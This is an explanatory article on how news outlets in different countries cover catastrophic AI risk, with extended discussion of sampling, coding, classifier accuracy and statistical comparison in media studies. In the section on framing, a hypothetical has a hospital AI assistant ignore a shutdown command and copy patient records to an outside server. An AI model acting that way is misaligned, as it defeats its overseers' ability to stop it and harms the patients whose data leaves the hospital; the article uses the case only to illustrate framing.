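# How National News Media Differ in Covering Catastrophic AI Risk

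## AI risk frames and national media systems

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) varies by country, as do the dangers journalists associate with it. Communication researchers have tried to measure this variation since the late 2010s. They want to know whether journalists in different countries report different dangers from the same technology and, if so, whether the cause is the country's politics and industry or the habits of its press.

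News outlets in different countries emphasize different AI harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among articles that mentioned some harm from AI, about 45% of those from South African outlets dealt with inequality, economic damage or the environment, compared with 25% of those from Israeli outlets.

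Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the subset that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon poses a catastrophic risk, but not necessarily an existential one. Biased hiring software can seriously harm the people it rejects, but it poses neither kind of risk.

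Researchers who classify news articles rarely use exactly these categories. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a larger study of 27 countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a category called "existential risks" that includes human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that ends in war. They put instructions for chemical and biological weapons under "content safety", along with child abuse material and toxic speech. Their six-country study has no existential category. Its nearest equivalent covers AI safety, failures and limitations, so a story about a chatbot's weak guardrails counts the same as one about human extinction. Percentages from either study are hard to interpret without the category definitions.

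### Frames, agendas and media systems

The usual source for the idea of a frame is the American communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given article may do only one or two of these. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

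Framing can change decisions even when the facts stay fixed. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of participants. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under it, 22% chose it.

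A frame's omissions may matter as much as its contents. Entman notes that in the American debate before the Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and barely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, a newspaper that treats AI purely as a privacy matter can omit the risk that humans might lose control of AI without ever denying that risk.

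In agenda setting, the amount of news coverage an issue gets influences how important people consider it. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers judge an issue's importance by the amount of information in a story and the story's position. In Texas, the share of poll respondents who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, even though crime was falling. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, report that public concern had a correlation of 0.70 with the pattern of newspaper crime coverage and 0.78 with stories that showed crime as a threat to the average person. They call the evidence from scores of agenda-setting studies mixed, but on the whole favourable to the theory.

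The effect of AI coverage on public opinion is mostly an assumption. In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies and noted, among other gaps, a lack of research connecting how the media portray AI with how the public sees it. So if one country's press writes more about extinction, we can't conclude that its readers are more afraid.

A media system is a country's news organisations together with the markets, laws, political ties and professional norms that shape them. In *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World*, Hallin and Mancini compare these systems by their media markets, the ties between media and politics, journalistic professionalism and the role of the state. The concept is loosely defined. Hallin (2020) admitted that he and Mancini had first treated "system" as a kind of common sense, and thought that the concept needed revision but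 was still worth keeping.

### One event, four frames

Suppose an American company admits that its new AI assistant, on trial in several European hospitals, ignored a shutdown command and copied patient records to an outside server. Four European newspapers might each run one of the following stories.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI system disobeyed a shutdown command, and more capable systems are coming | Companies build systems that nobody knows how to control | The companies are gambling with everyone's lives | An international halt, or binding limits on the most capable systems |
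| Data protection | Patients' records left the hospital | The company and the hospitals neglected legal safeguards | They violated the patients' rights | An investigation, a fine and tighter rules on health data |
| Sovereignty | Hospitals depend on software that a foreign company controls | Governments bought abroad instead of building at home | Politicians gave away a public responsibility | Public money for European models and data centres |
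| Competitiveness | No European company has a product good enough to replace it | Investment is thin and approval is slow | Complacency is costing the continent jobs and growth | Lighter rules and more capital for start-ups |

All four stories could be entirely accurate. The shutdown command is the main subject of the extinction story, but it might appear in the ninth paragraph of the data-protection story and not at all in the competitiveness story.

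The sovereignty and competitiveness frames are easy to confuse because both focus on a domestic weakness, but they favor different remedies. Someone who cares about sovereignty may accept a slower, more expensive assistant as long as Europeans control it, but someone who cares about competitiveness probably won't. The competitiveness frame is also fairly favorable to AI, because the danger it describes is that Europe will have too little of it.

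This makes it hard to measure coverage by counting articles. A researcher who records only whether an article mentions a danger will group all four stories together. Classifying articles as positive or negative will separate some of them, but for reasons that have little to do with what each newspaper is warning about.

### Volume, tone and type of risk

Studies of AI news often fail to separate how much a country's press writes about AI, how negative the coverage is, and which risks it names. Agenda-setting researchers make a roughly similar distinction between the prominence of an issue, which they call the first level of agenda setting, and the prominence of its attributes, which they call the second. Weaver and colleagues describe studies that divide those attributes into substantive ones, such as a candidate's experience, and affective ones, meaning whether the description is favourable.

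The amount of news coverage and its tone can have opposite effects on public concern. Before the 1990 German election, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of the problems of the former East Germany, yet exposure to *Bild* was associated with less concern about those problems later. Schoenbach and Semetko, whose study Weaver and colleagues summarise, attributed this to tone, because almost all of *Bild*'s stories were full of optimistic predictions. A rise in the number of AI articles is therefore weak evidence that alarm has increased.

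The tone of AI coverage is a poor guide to what journalists think of AI in particular. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to judge articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that about 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, against 13–15% in the other regions. But about 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative too, so the higher figure for AI does not by itself show that North American journalists were especially worried about AI.

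A press can be thoroughly negative about AI while hardly mentioning extinction. The best evidence is the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers freely accessible English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to search 42,853 articles on AI and found 16,312 that described at least one negative impact. About half of these articles (50.6%) dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third with legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them.

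That comes to roughly 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. Even in Europe and the Middle East, the regions with the highest share, only 9% of the articles on harms covered existential risks. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o made a fair number of mistakes when it sorted harms into categories, but those errors could hardly account for the gap between 7% and 51%.

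The classification the researchers started from had no category for existential harms, but they added one after two of them had read and labelled 1,060 summaries of harms from the articles.

Other studies can't show the absence of extinction talk so clearly, because they did not measure it. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, examined 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Coverage grew more critical over the decade, and more than half of the articles referred to at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. Their software searched only for words from those four categories, so it would have counted an article about human extinction only if the article also mentioned a topic such as privacy.

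In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) coded 399 articles published in five American newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. They recorded topic, tone and type of risk separately, and scored how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised. Coverage of misuse, job losses and privacy scored high for specificity, while coverage of threats to human existence and AI that runs out of control was vague. In Entman's sense of prominence, a risk needs more than a passing mention to be prominent. He also warned researchers against simply adding up positive and negative statements as though readers noticed them all equally.

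*Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis (a systematic coding of texts into categories) of three American dailies, fits the same pattern. It found that their coverage was cautious in tone and emphasized everyday uses and current impacts more than speculative futures.

### From single countries to many

The early studies revealed little about national differences because they covered so few countries. Chuan and colleagues studied only the United States. Nguyen and Hekman studied three American outlets and one British one, which they chose for their international reach and interest in technology. Sanguinetti reviewed 55 studies from between 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 31 included American or British media, and 23 covered English-speaking media exclusively. Another 14 dealt only with other countries, mostly in Europe, and ten compared countries or regions. Sanguinetti searched two academic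 databases in English, so the review probably misses some work in other languages.

Both of those early samples also end before the events that put catastrophic risk on front pages:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the pause letter, an open letter, calls for a halt of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: the extinction statement, a single sentence with prominent AI researchers and executives among its signatories, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
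- November 2023: the British government hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

ChatGPT's release sharply increased news coverage of AI. Two studies in Sanguinetti's review each found about six times as many articles on AI in the six months after the release as in the six months before. A sample that ends in 2021 can't show how different national presses handled the warnings of 2023, and one that pools 2022 with 2024 may obscure the differences between them.

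Comparisons across several countries became more common from 2023, when Wang, Downey and Yang published a study of British, Chinese and Indian newspapers. By 2025, Ittefaq and colleagues had covered 12 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos followed with two studies that same year, and Piper and Pearman published theirs in October 2026.

As studies covered more countries, researchers offered more explanations for the differences in coverage. According to Sanguinetti, Ittefaq and colleagues attribute them to journalistic cultures, with Western media stressing the individual and data privacy and Southeast Asian media stressing the collective and development. Wang and colleagues point instead to each country's political and cultural circumstances. Piper and Pearman's results suggest that part of the contrast has little to do with AI, since North American news is more negative in general.

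Studies that cover more countries have not added many more languages. Piper and Pearman's Chinese and Middle Eastern articles all come from English-language news organisations, and Allaham and colleagues collected only English text from their 27 countries. In a country where most people read the news in another language, an English-language outlet may write largely for foreigners, expatriates and a local elite, so the dangers it reports could differ a good deal from those in the papers that most of the population reads.

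## How news in several languages is sampled, coded and compared

Relying on English-language outlets is one of several ways a comparison of national AI coverage can go wrong. Researchers have to choose outlets, search for articles, discard irrelevant ones, write a codebook (a list of categories with rules for applying them), code the articles, check the coding and compare countries. A mistake is worse when it affects one country more than another, because it then looks like a national difference. If it affects every country equally, it distorts the totals but may leave the differences between countries roughly intact.

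*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* (Lind, Schoonvelde and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 854 quantitative text studies from 2016 to 2020. Only about 45% of the studies justified the comparability of their samples across languages and countries, and 10% reported any check on their choice of model. Errors made early in a study are the hardest to repair, because archives change and researchers may be unable to collect the same articles again.

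### Choosing outlets

One approach is to match outlets by type. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) sampled one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Such pairs never match perfectly. The American quality paper was *The Wall Street Journal* and the British one was *The Guardian*, so a comparison might show American journalists dwelling on the economics of AI only because the *Journal* serves business readers. The study pooled the four countries, so this doesn't affect its conclusions.

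The alternative is to collect whatever is online. For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues started with about 1.2 million web addresses. They kept only those from national news sites that had a political-bias rating, which left 163,314, and downloaded 26% of those articles. Paywalls, registration walls and dead links blocked the rest. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5%. If the serious newspapers in one country charge for access and those in another don't, the first country's sample will over-represent free sites, which may cover AI quite differently.

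Sampling outlets that write for foreign readers can also distort comparisons between countries. The 27-country study represents the German press with 253 English-language articles, the French with 217, the Chinese with 549 and the Japanese with 1,560. Such outlets can create an apparent national difference that doesn't exist in the domestic press. They may also borrow the vocabulary of American and British news, which would hide real differences between the domestic presses.

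Researchers can even assign an outlet to the wrong country. Allaham and colleagues counted Channel NewsAsia, a broadcaster based in Singapore, as American. It supplied only 1.5% of the American articles, so the error had little effect, but misassigning the same number of articles could matter a lot for a country with only 200.

### Search words and false hits

Zai and colleagues searched a newspaper database for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviations "AI" and "KI" because these returned too many irrelevant matches, such as authors' initials. As a result, they missed articles that use only the abbreviation. If journalists in one language spell the term out less often than journalists in another, this kind of search will miss more of their coverage.

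Allaham and colleagues built a longer list of search terms by extracting common phrases from *New York Times* articles on AI, then adding phrases from a database of AI failures. The list includes "driverless car", "facial recognition" and "virtual reality". Broad terms like these increase the total number of articles counted. If newspapers in two countries publish the same number of articles on extinction, the country with more articles on driverless cars will have a lower share on extinction.

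Word-for-word translation makes things worse because translated keywords, as Lind and colleagues point out, often find or miss different parts of a debate. The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for *KI-Sicherheit* ("AI safety") will also return articles on hacking. Germans commonly use *existenzbedrohend*, an obvious translation of "existential", when a business or household is about to lose its livelihood. A researcher who translated an English word list literally could conclude that German newspapers covered existential AI risk heavily when they were writing about illustrators losing work. The best check is probably to have native speakers read a random sample of each country's AI articles and count the relevant articles that the search missed.

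False hits also change a topic's measured prevalence. Zai and colleagues found 2,594 articles, but coders dropped those that mentioned AI without interpreting it, such as event listings, which left 1,588. If 100 of the remaining articles had discussed extinction, they would have made up 3.9% of the original sample and 6.3% of the cleaned one. Two countries with identical coverage could therefore look different if researchers cleaned one sample more thoroughly.

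Language models aren't necessarily good at this cleaning. In the 27-country study, human coders judged that 97 of 1,060 machine-written summaries of harms described no harm. GPT-4o, given the same option, recognised about five of the 97 and assigned nearly all the others to a risk category.

### Writing the codebook

Lind and colleagues recommend starting from one definition that applies everywhere, then working out how people express it in each language. A definition of extinction is fairly easy to share, but many codebooks have no separate category for extinction.

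Two countries could have the same percentage of articles in the six-country study's category for AI safety, failures and limitations, yet those articles could have almost nothing in common. The category is broad enough to include the welfare of AI systems, but weapons and mass harm caused by people belong to another category, along with disinformation and fraud. Among American outlets, Allaham and colleagues noticed that articles in the safety category tended to be about chatbots with crude guardrails on left-leaning sites and about the annihilation of humankind on right-leaning sites.

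Zai and colleagues used a "boon and bane" frame that covers both euphoria about a new age and fear of human extinction. Coders separated the two by recording whether the position was for or against AI. The negative side of the economic frame combines job losses with dependence on other countries and falling behind in global competition, so the coding doesn't separate the sovereignty frame from the competitiveness frame.

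### Four ways of coding

| Method | How it works | Typical problem across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | Trained people read each article and apply the codebook | National teams interpret the rules differently |
| Dictionary | Software counts words from a fixed list | The list catches more in one language than in another |
| Topic model | Software groups words that tend to occur together, and researchers interpret the groups | Untranslated articles group by language instead of subject |
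| Large language model | A model receives the codebook as instructions and labels each text | Accuracy varies by language, often without any visible sign |

Hand coding handles irony, context and implication best, but it is slow. Zai and colleagues needed eleven coders, two training sessions and three rounds of test coding for two languages, and few research teams could do the same for ten languages.

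A dictionary takes little work to apply, and anyone can inspect it and run it again. Lind, Eberl and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of building one to detect migration frames in seven languages, and none matched hand coding perfectly. A dictionary of extinction terms would miss a columnist who wonders whether our grandchildren will still be alive, and it would wrongly include a review of a *Terminator* film.

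Topic models need a common language, so researchers usually translate everything first. Ozornina and Haim (2026), in *Unpacking Translation Effects*, tested how much the choice of target language matters. They used 3,760 United Nations texts in Russian and German versions, which should contain the same topics in the same proportions. They translated the Russian texts into German and, in a second test, both sets into English. Translating into English gave a more even distribution of topics across the two sets but shrank the vocabulary considerably. They found the same pattern in a smaller collection of journalistic texts.

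A smaller vocabulary could matter here because a translation program has to render each *Sicherheit* as either "safety" or "security". Commercial translation services also change constantly, and Chan, Zeng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reproducible Extraction of Cross-lingual Topics (rectr)* that results based on Google Translate are not reproducible in the long run. Some researchers now avoid translation by using multilingual embeddings, which give sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, whatever their language. *Cross-lingual classification of political texts using multilingual sentence embeddings* reports that classifiers moved to a new language tend to lose less reliability with these embeddings than with machine translation.

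Large language models can take context into account and accept text in many languages, but their performance is uneven:

- *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, found that GPT-4o did noticeably worse in some languages than in English. These included Chinese and German, which have plenty of training text.
- *Universal NER v2* (2026) asked three language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three marked 30–60% fewer than human annotators did.
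- Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, had models classify Luxembourgish news comments in the original and in three translations. GPT-5 did best on the English version, while DeepSeek-V3 did best on the original.

Translating into English does not consistently help or hurt, so researchers have to test the model they plan to use on their own task and in each language.

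Errors accumulate when coding takes several stages. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out articles that described an impact of AI, summarise the negative impacts and then classify each summary. If each stage kept 90% of the relevant material, only 73% would remain after all three. If GPT-4o left an extinction warning out of a summary, the classification stage could not recover it. The prompt printed in their appendix also defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, a definition apparently copied from the entry for ethical risks. Since GPT-4o still found nearly all the existential cases, either the mistake is only in the appendix or the model relied on the category's name.

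### Manual and automated coding of one AI debate

Zai and colleagues test most directly whether the choice of method changes the conclusions about AI news. The articles they studied run from November 2020 to mid-November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In the manual analysis, coders recorded each frame, who expressed it and whether that speaker was for or against AI. In the automated analysis, one program extracted the people and organisations that appeared as grammatical subjects. A topic model then sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics and accounted for positive or negative tone. Two of the researchers assigned each topic to a frame based on its 15 most typical words.

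| Share of speakers or frames | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists as speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Political actors | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Scientific actors | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Economic actors | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific uncertainty frame | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |

The two methods gave roughly the same results for frames, with progress first and ethics last among the six predefined frames. They differed on who was speaking, mainly because journalists rarely name themselves in their own articles, while politicians appear with a name and a title. The program also couldn't distinguish a politician who spoke about AI from one the article only mentioned. Zai and colleagues report no significant association between actor type and method, with a chi-square of 56.2 and p = 0.22. That p-value must be an error, because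 a chi-square of 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom gives a p far below 0.001.

The methods also gave different results for tone. In the progress and economic frames, human coders found mostly positive positions, while the topic model's results were mostly negative. The topic model used combinations of words without their context, so an article about AI that detects cancer might be classed as negative because of the word "cancer".

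That is a serious weakness for research on catastrophic risk, because only the position separates a prediction of extinction from one of paradise in this codebook. A reader who compared a hand-coded study of Britain with an automated study of Germany might conclude that politicians dominate the German debate and that Germans are gloomier, when the software had produced both differences. Newer language models would probably do better than these tools, but Zai and colleagues didn't test any.

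### Agreement and accuracy

Two coders can agree often by chance alone, especially when a category is rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Suppose two people code 100 articles for extinction. Both answer yes for 5 articles, both answer no for 91, and they disagree on 4. They agree 96% of the time, but 14 of their 200 answers are yes and 186 are no, so if all the answers were paired at random, about 13.1% of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/13.1, or about 0.69, which is below the 0.8 that researchers usually aim for. If both coders had answered yes for 48 articles and no for 48, the same four disagreements would give an alpha of 0.92.

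Zai and colleagues reported a different measure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which was 0.70 for frames. It treats every category as equally likely by chance, so it would be 0.92 in both of my examples. Agreement scores from different studies may therefore not be directly comparable.

Allaham and colleagues report an alpha of 0.97 for the 27-country study. That is very high for about 30 categories, but the two coders were authors who had developed many of the categories, so other coders might agree less.

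The F1 score measures how well a classifier matches human coding. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall (or sensitivity), the share of true cases that the classifier flags. In the same study, human coders put 38 of the 1,060 summaries in the existential category. GPT-4o flagged about 36 of these, a recall of 95%. It also wrongly flagged about 12 others, so its precision was 75% (36 of 48). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.84.

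F1 doesn't show whether a classifier counts too many cases or too few. GPT-4o counted 48 cases where the human coders counted 38. A classifier with the two figures reversed, 95% precision and 75% recall, would also have an F1 of 0.84 but would count only 30. A classifier could therefore have the same F1 in two languages and still produce very different counts from identical coverage.

### When a classifier works better in one language

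Suppose 7% of AI articles in each of two countries discuss extinction. A classifier has a specificity of 98% in both languages, meaning that it leaves out 98% of articles that don't discuss extinction. Its sensitivity is 80% in the first language and 60% in the second.

| Per 1,000 articles | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that discuss extinction | 70 | 70 |
| Correctly found | 56 | 42 |
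| Wrongly included (2% of 930) | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Observed prevalence | 7.5% | 6.1% |

Country A now seems to worry more about extinction, although the coverage is identical. If the researcher knows the error rates, a simple formula recovers the truth:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Country A, this is (0.0746 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0546 / 0.78, or 7%. For Country B, it is 0.0406 / 0.58, also 7%.

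The correction works only with separate error rates for each language. Using the average sensitivity of 70% for both would give estimates of 8.0% and 6.0%, widening the false gap. Specificity matters even more when a topic is rare. If it fell from 98% to 96% in Country A, the observed prevalence would rise to 9.3%, a bigger change than the 20-point difference in sensitivity produced.

Estimating these rates takes a lot of hand coding. Even with 70 true cases in one language, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Allaham and colleagues had 38 existential cases for 27 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. They report accuracy only for the whole sample.

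A classifier with high overall accuracy can still bias a study's results. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) showed this in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, using 448,000 comments from news sites. They compared human ratings of toxicity with those of Perspective, a widely used classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic in an analysis based on Perspective's labels, but that relationship disappeared when the researchers used the human labels. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported measures of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classifier errors.

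### Comparing countries

Articles from the same outlet resemble each other because they share editors, reporters and a house style. The hundredth article from one newspaper therefore adds less information about a country's press than the first article from one not yet sampled.

The design effect measures how much precision a sample loses when articles from the same outlet resemble each other. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of articles per outlet and r is the correlation between articles from the same outlet. For 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the sample carries about as much information as 200 independent articles. If 7% of the articles discuss extinction, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,200 independent articles.

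A chi-square test checks whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would usually produce, but the standard version assumes that every article is independent. Suppose extinction appears in 7% of 1,200 articles from one country and 10% of 1,200 from another. The standard test gives a chi-square of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a national difference. Dividing the chi-square by the design effect, to correct for articles that are not independent, reduces it to about 1.2 and raises the p-value to 0.28, which is very weak evidence.

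Allaham and colleagues ran their chi-square tests on articles. The largest of their seven statistics was 54.76, compared with a significance threshold of 11.07 for six countries. A design effect of 5.95 would reduce even that statistic to 9.2, below the threshold. They don't report the actual correlation within outlets, so the national differences may still be real.

In their smaller samples, most articles come from a single outlet, and no correction can fix that. *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and *Daily Maverick* 72% of the South African ones, so a difference between Israel and South Africa is largely a difference between two newsrooms. Adding outlets helps much more than adding articles. With the same correlation of 0.05, 1,200 articles spread evenly over 60 outlets would be equivalent to about 615 independent ones, three times as many as if they came from 12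 outlets.

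## Automated counts of AI risks in the news of many countries

The comparisons of AI news that cover the most countries include many articles but few outlets per country. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues draws on 168 outlets, about six per country, and Ittefaq and colleagues used one newspaper for each of their 12 countries. Two other automated counts are a six-country study by Allaham's team and an index of "AI anxiety" in ten newspapers. Of these four, only the 27-country study has a separate category for existential risk.

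### Existential risk in 27 countries

Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles on harms, much less often than several more ordinary concerns. Lost jobs, unstable markets and other economic risks appeared in 25.3%, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86%.

The 7.24% measures how often journalists' warnings about AI concern existential risk. The share of all 42,853 AI articles, about 2.8%, is closer to how often a reader of AI news would come across the subject. Both figures are probably a little high. If GPT-4o overcounted existential risks throughout as much as it did in the hand-coded sample, the true figures would be nearer 5.7% and 2.2%.

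The category also misses a good deal of catastrophic risk. Allaham and colleagues counted weapons instructions as content safety risks and cyberattacks as legal and rights-related risks. They sorted harms into 12 broad categories but published prevalence figures for only six, because GPT-4o found too few true cases in the others. Its average F1 across all categories was 0.60, against 0.84 for existential risks. System and operational risks, one of the six categories they dropped, was the third largest of the 12, with 14% of all the harms GPT-4o found. It includes malfunctions that endanger lives and unsafe autonomous systems in transport, energy and the military, so an article about an AI system that caused a mass-casualty accident could easily have ended up there.

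The regions differ less than one might expect. In the table below, the article counts cover all AI articles, but the risk percentages cover only those that described a harm.

| Region | AI articles | Main contributors | Societal risks | Existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,693 | Nigeria 55%, South Africa 29% | 55.6% | Lowest of the six |
| Asia | 10,413 | India 48%, Japan 15% | 48.6% | Below 9.0% |
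| Europe | 7,081 | Britain 68%, Ireland 19% | 52.2% | 9.0% |
| Middle East | 1,488 | Israel 92%, Turkey 8% | 43.0% | 9.0% |
| North America | 20,322 | United States 91%, Canada 9% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Oceania | 1,842 | Australia 65%, New Zealand 35% | 50.2% | Below 9.0% |

The European figure of 9.0% mostly reflects coverage in Britain and Ireland, which supplied 87% of the European articles, and is almost no evidence about the continental press. Malta supplied more articles than Germany or France. German, French and Italian articles together make up 7% of the European total, so the figure would have moved by less than one percentage point if none of them had mentioned existential risk, or if a fifth of them had.

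The Middle Eastern figure of 9.0% comes mostly from Israeli articles. If articles from the region described harms as often as those in the whole sample, the figure is based on about 570 articles and has a margin of error of 2.4 points, without adjusting for articles that come from the same outlet. North America's 6.7% is within that margin. The United States strongly influences the global figure because it supplied 43% of the articles.

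In every region, societal risks ranked first and legal and rights-related risks second. Allaham and colleagues suggest that common pressures on the English-language press may explain this, such as the technology industry's influence and shared ideas of what counts as news. That seems plausible, but it means the similarity may not extend to news in other languages. English-language outlets in Lagos, Delhi and Dublin can all run the same agency story about a warning from San Francisco, and this kind of count would record the same concern in three countries.

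Gaps in the sample probably matter more than any errors GPT-4o made. The sample is missing articles lost to paywalls and has no Latin American outlets. The researchers also excluded outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as questionable or conspiratorial, which may have removed some Chinese and Russian state media.

### Six countries and seven risk categories

For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used a classification from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm, 64% of them American. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each type of risk. The last column gives the chi-square statistic, not corrected for clustering by outlet; the significance threshold is 11.07.

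| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% | 54.76 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 46.9 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% | 25.96 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 28.88 |
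| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% | 12.69 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% | Not significant |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 11.17 |

Allaham and colleagues interpret these differences as reflecting national priorities. They suggest that the high South African figure for socioeconomic harms may be connected with the importance of social justice there. The figures for discrimination may be connected with the conflicts in the Middle East, in Israel's case, and the legacy of apartheid, in South Africa's. They say that a proper interpretation would need local scholars.

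India is below the United States in five of the table's seven rows. It accounts for about half of the chi-square for socioeconomic risks and for AI safety, and nearly two-thirds for discrimination. GPT-4o found about 2.6 harms per article in India and Israel and about 3.0 to 3.1 in the other four countries. An article that lists fewer harms has fewer chances to fall into any given category. Indian outlets may care less about discrimination by AI, or they may just publish shorter articles. *The Times of India* and NDTV supplied three-quarters of the Indian sample, so the habits of two newsrooms alone could produce the difference.

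The category for AI system safety, failures and limitations is too broad to measure catastrophic risk. Only two of its subcategories fit well: AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. Allaham and colleagues report only a figure for the whole category, so the American 20.1% could consist largely of stories about chatbots that give wrong answers.

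The 27-country study gives a rough idea of what share of American articles in the safety category mention existential risks. It covers the same period and uses the same news database, GDELT. In it, only 6.7% of North American articles on harms mentioned existential risks. If both studies classified articles in the same way, such articles would make up at most a third of the American articles in the safety category.

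Other parts of catastrophic risk fall under three other categories in the table. Weapons and mass harm caused by people count as malicious use, a race between developers that leads them to release unsafe systems counts as a socioeconomic harm, and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI counts under human-computer interaction. Adding the four categories together wouldn't isolate coverage of catastrophic risk, since most of what they contain is unrelated to catastrophe.

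### Politics inside a country

Coverage differs about as much between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets as it does between regions. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found that across the 27 countries, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the articles on harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those in left-leaning outlets. This 2.3-point gap is the same size as the one between Europe and North America.

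The contrast is sometimes sharper within a region, but the article counts are very small. Among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, 23.1% of articles covered existential risks and 61.5% covered societal risks, percentages that would result from 3 and 8 articles out of 13. In Asia, right-leaning outlets also gave existential risks the most coverage, based on 25 articles.

In the American part of the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use, 12 percentage points above the American average. The six countries differed by less than 8 points. On discrimination and toxicity, right-leaning outlets were 16 points above the American average, while the countries differed by about 10 points. Socioeconomic harms varied more between countries, with a range of 19.5 points, than between groups of American outlets, where the range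 was 14.5.

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets can also mean opposite things by the same risk. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. On safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and left-leaning ones about weak guardrails. This last contrast is based on quotations rather than a count, but it is consistent with the 9.1% and 6.8% from the 27-country study.

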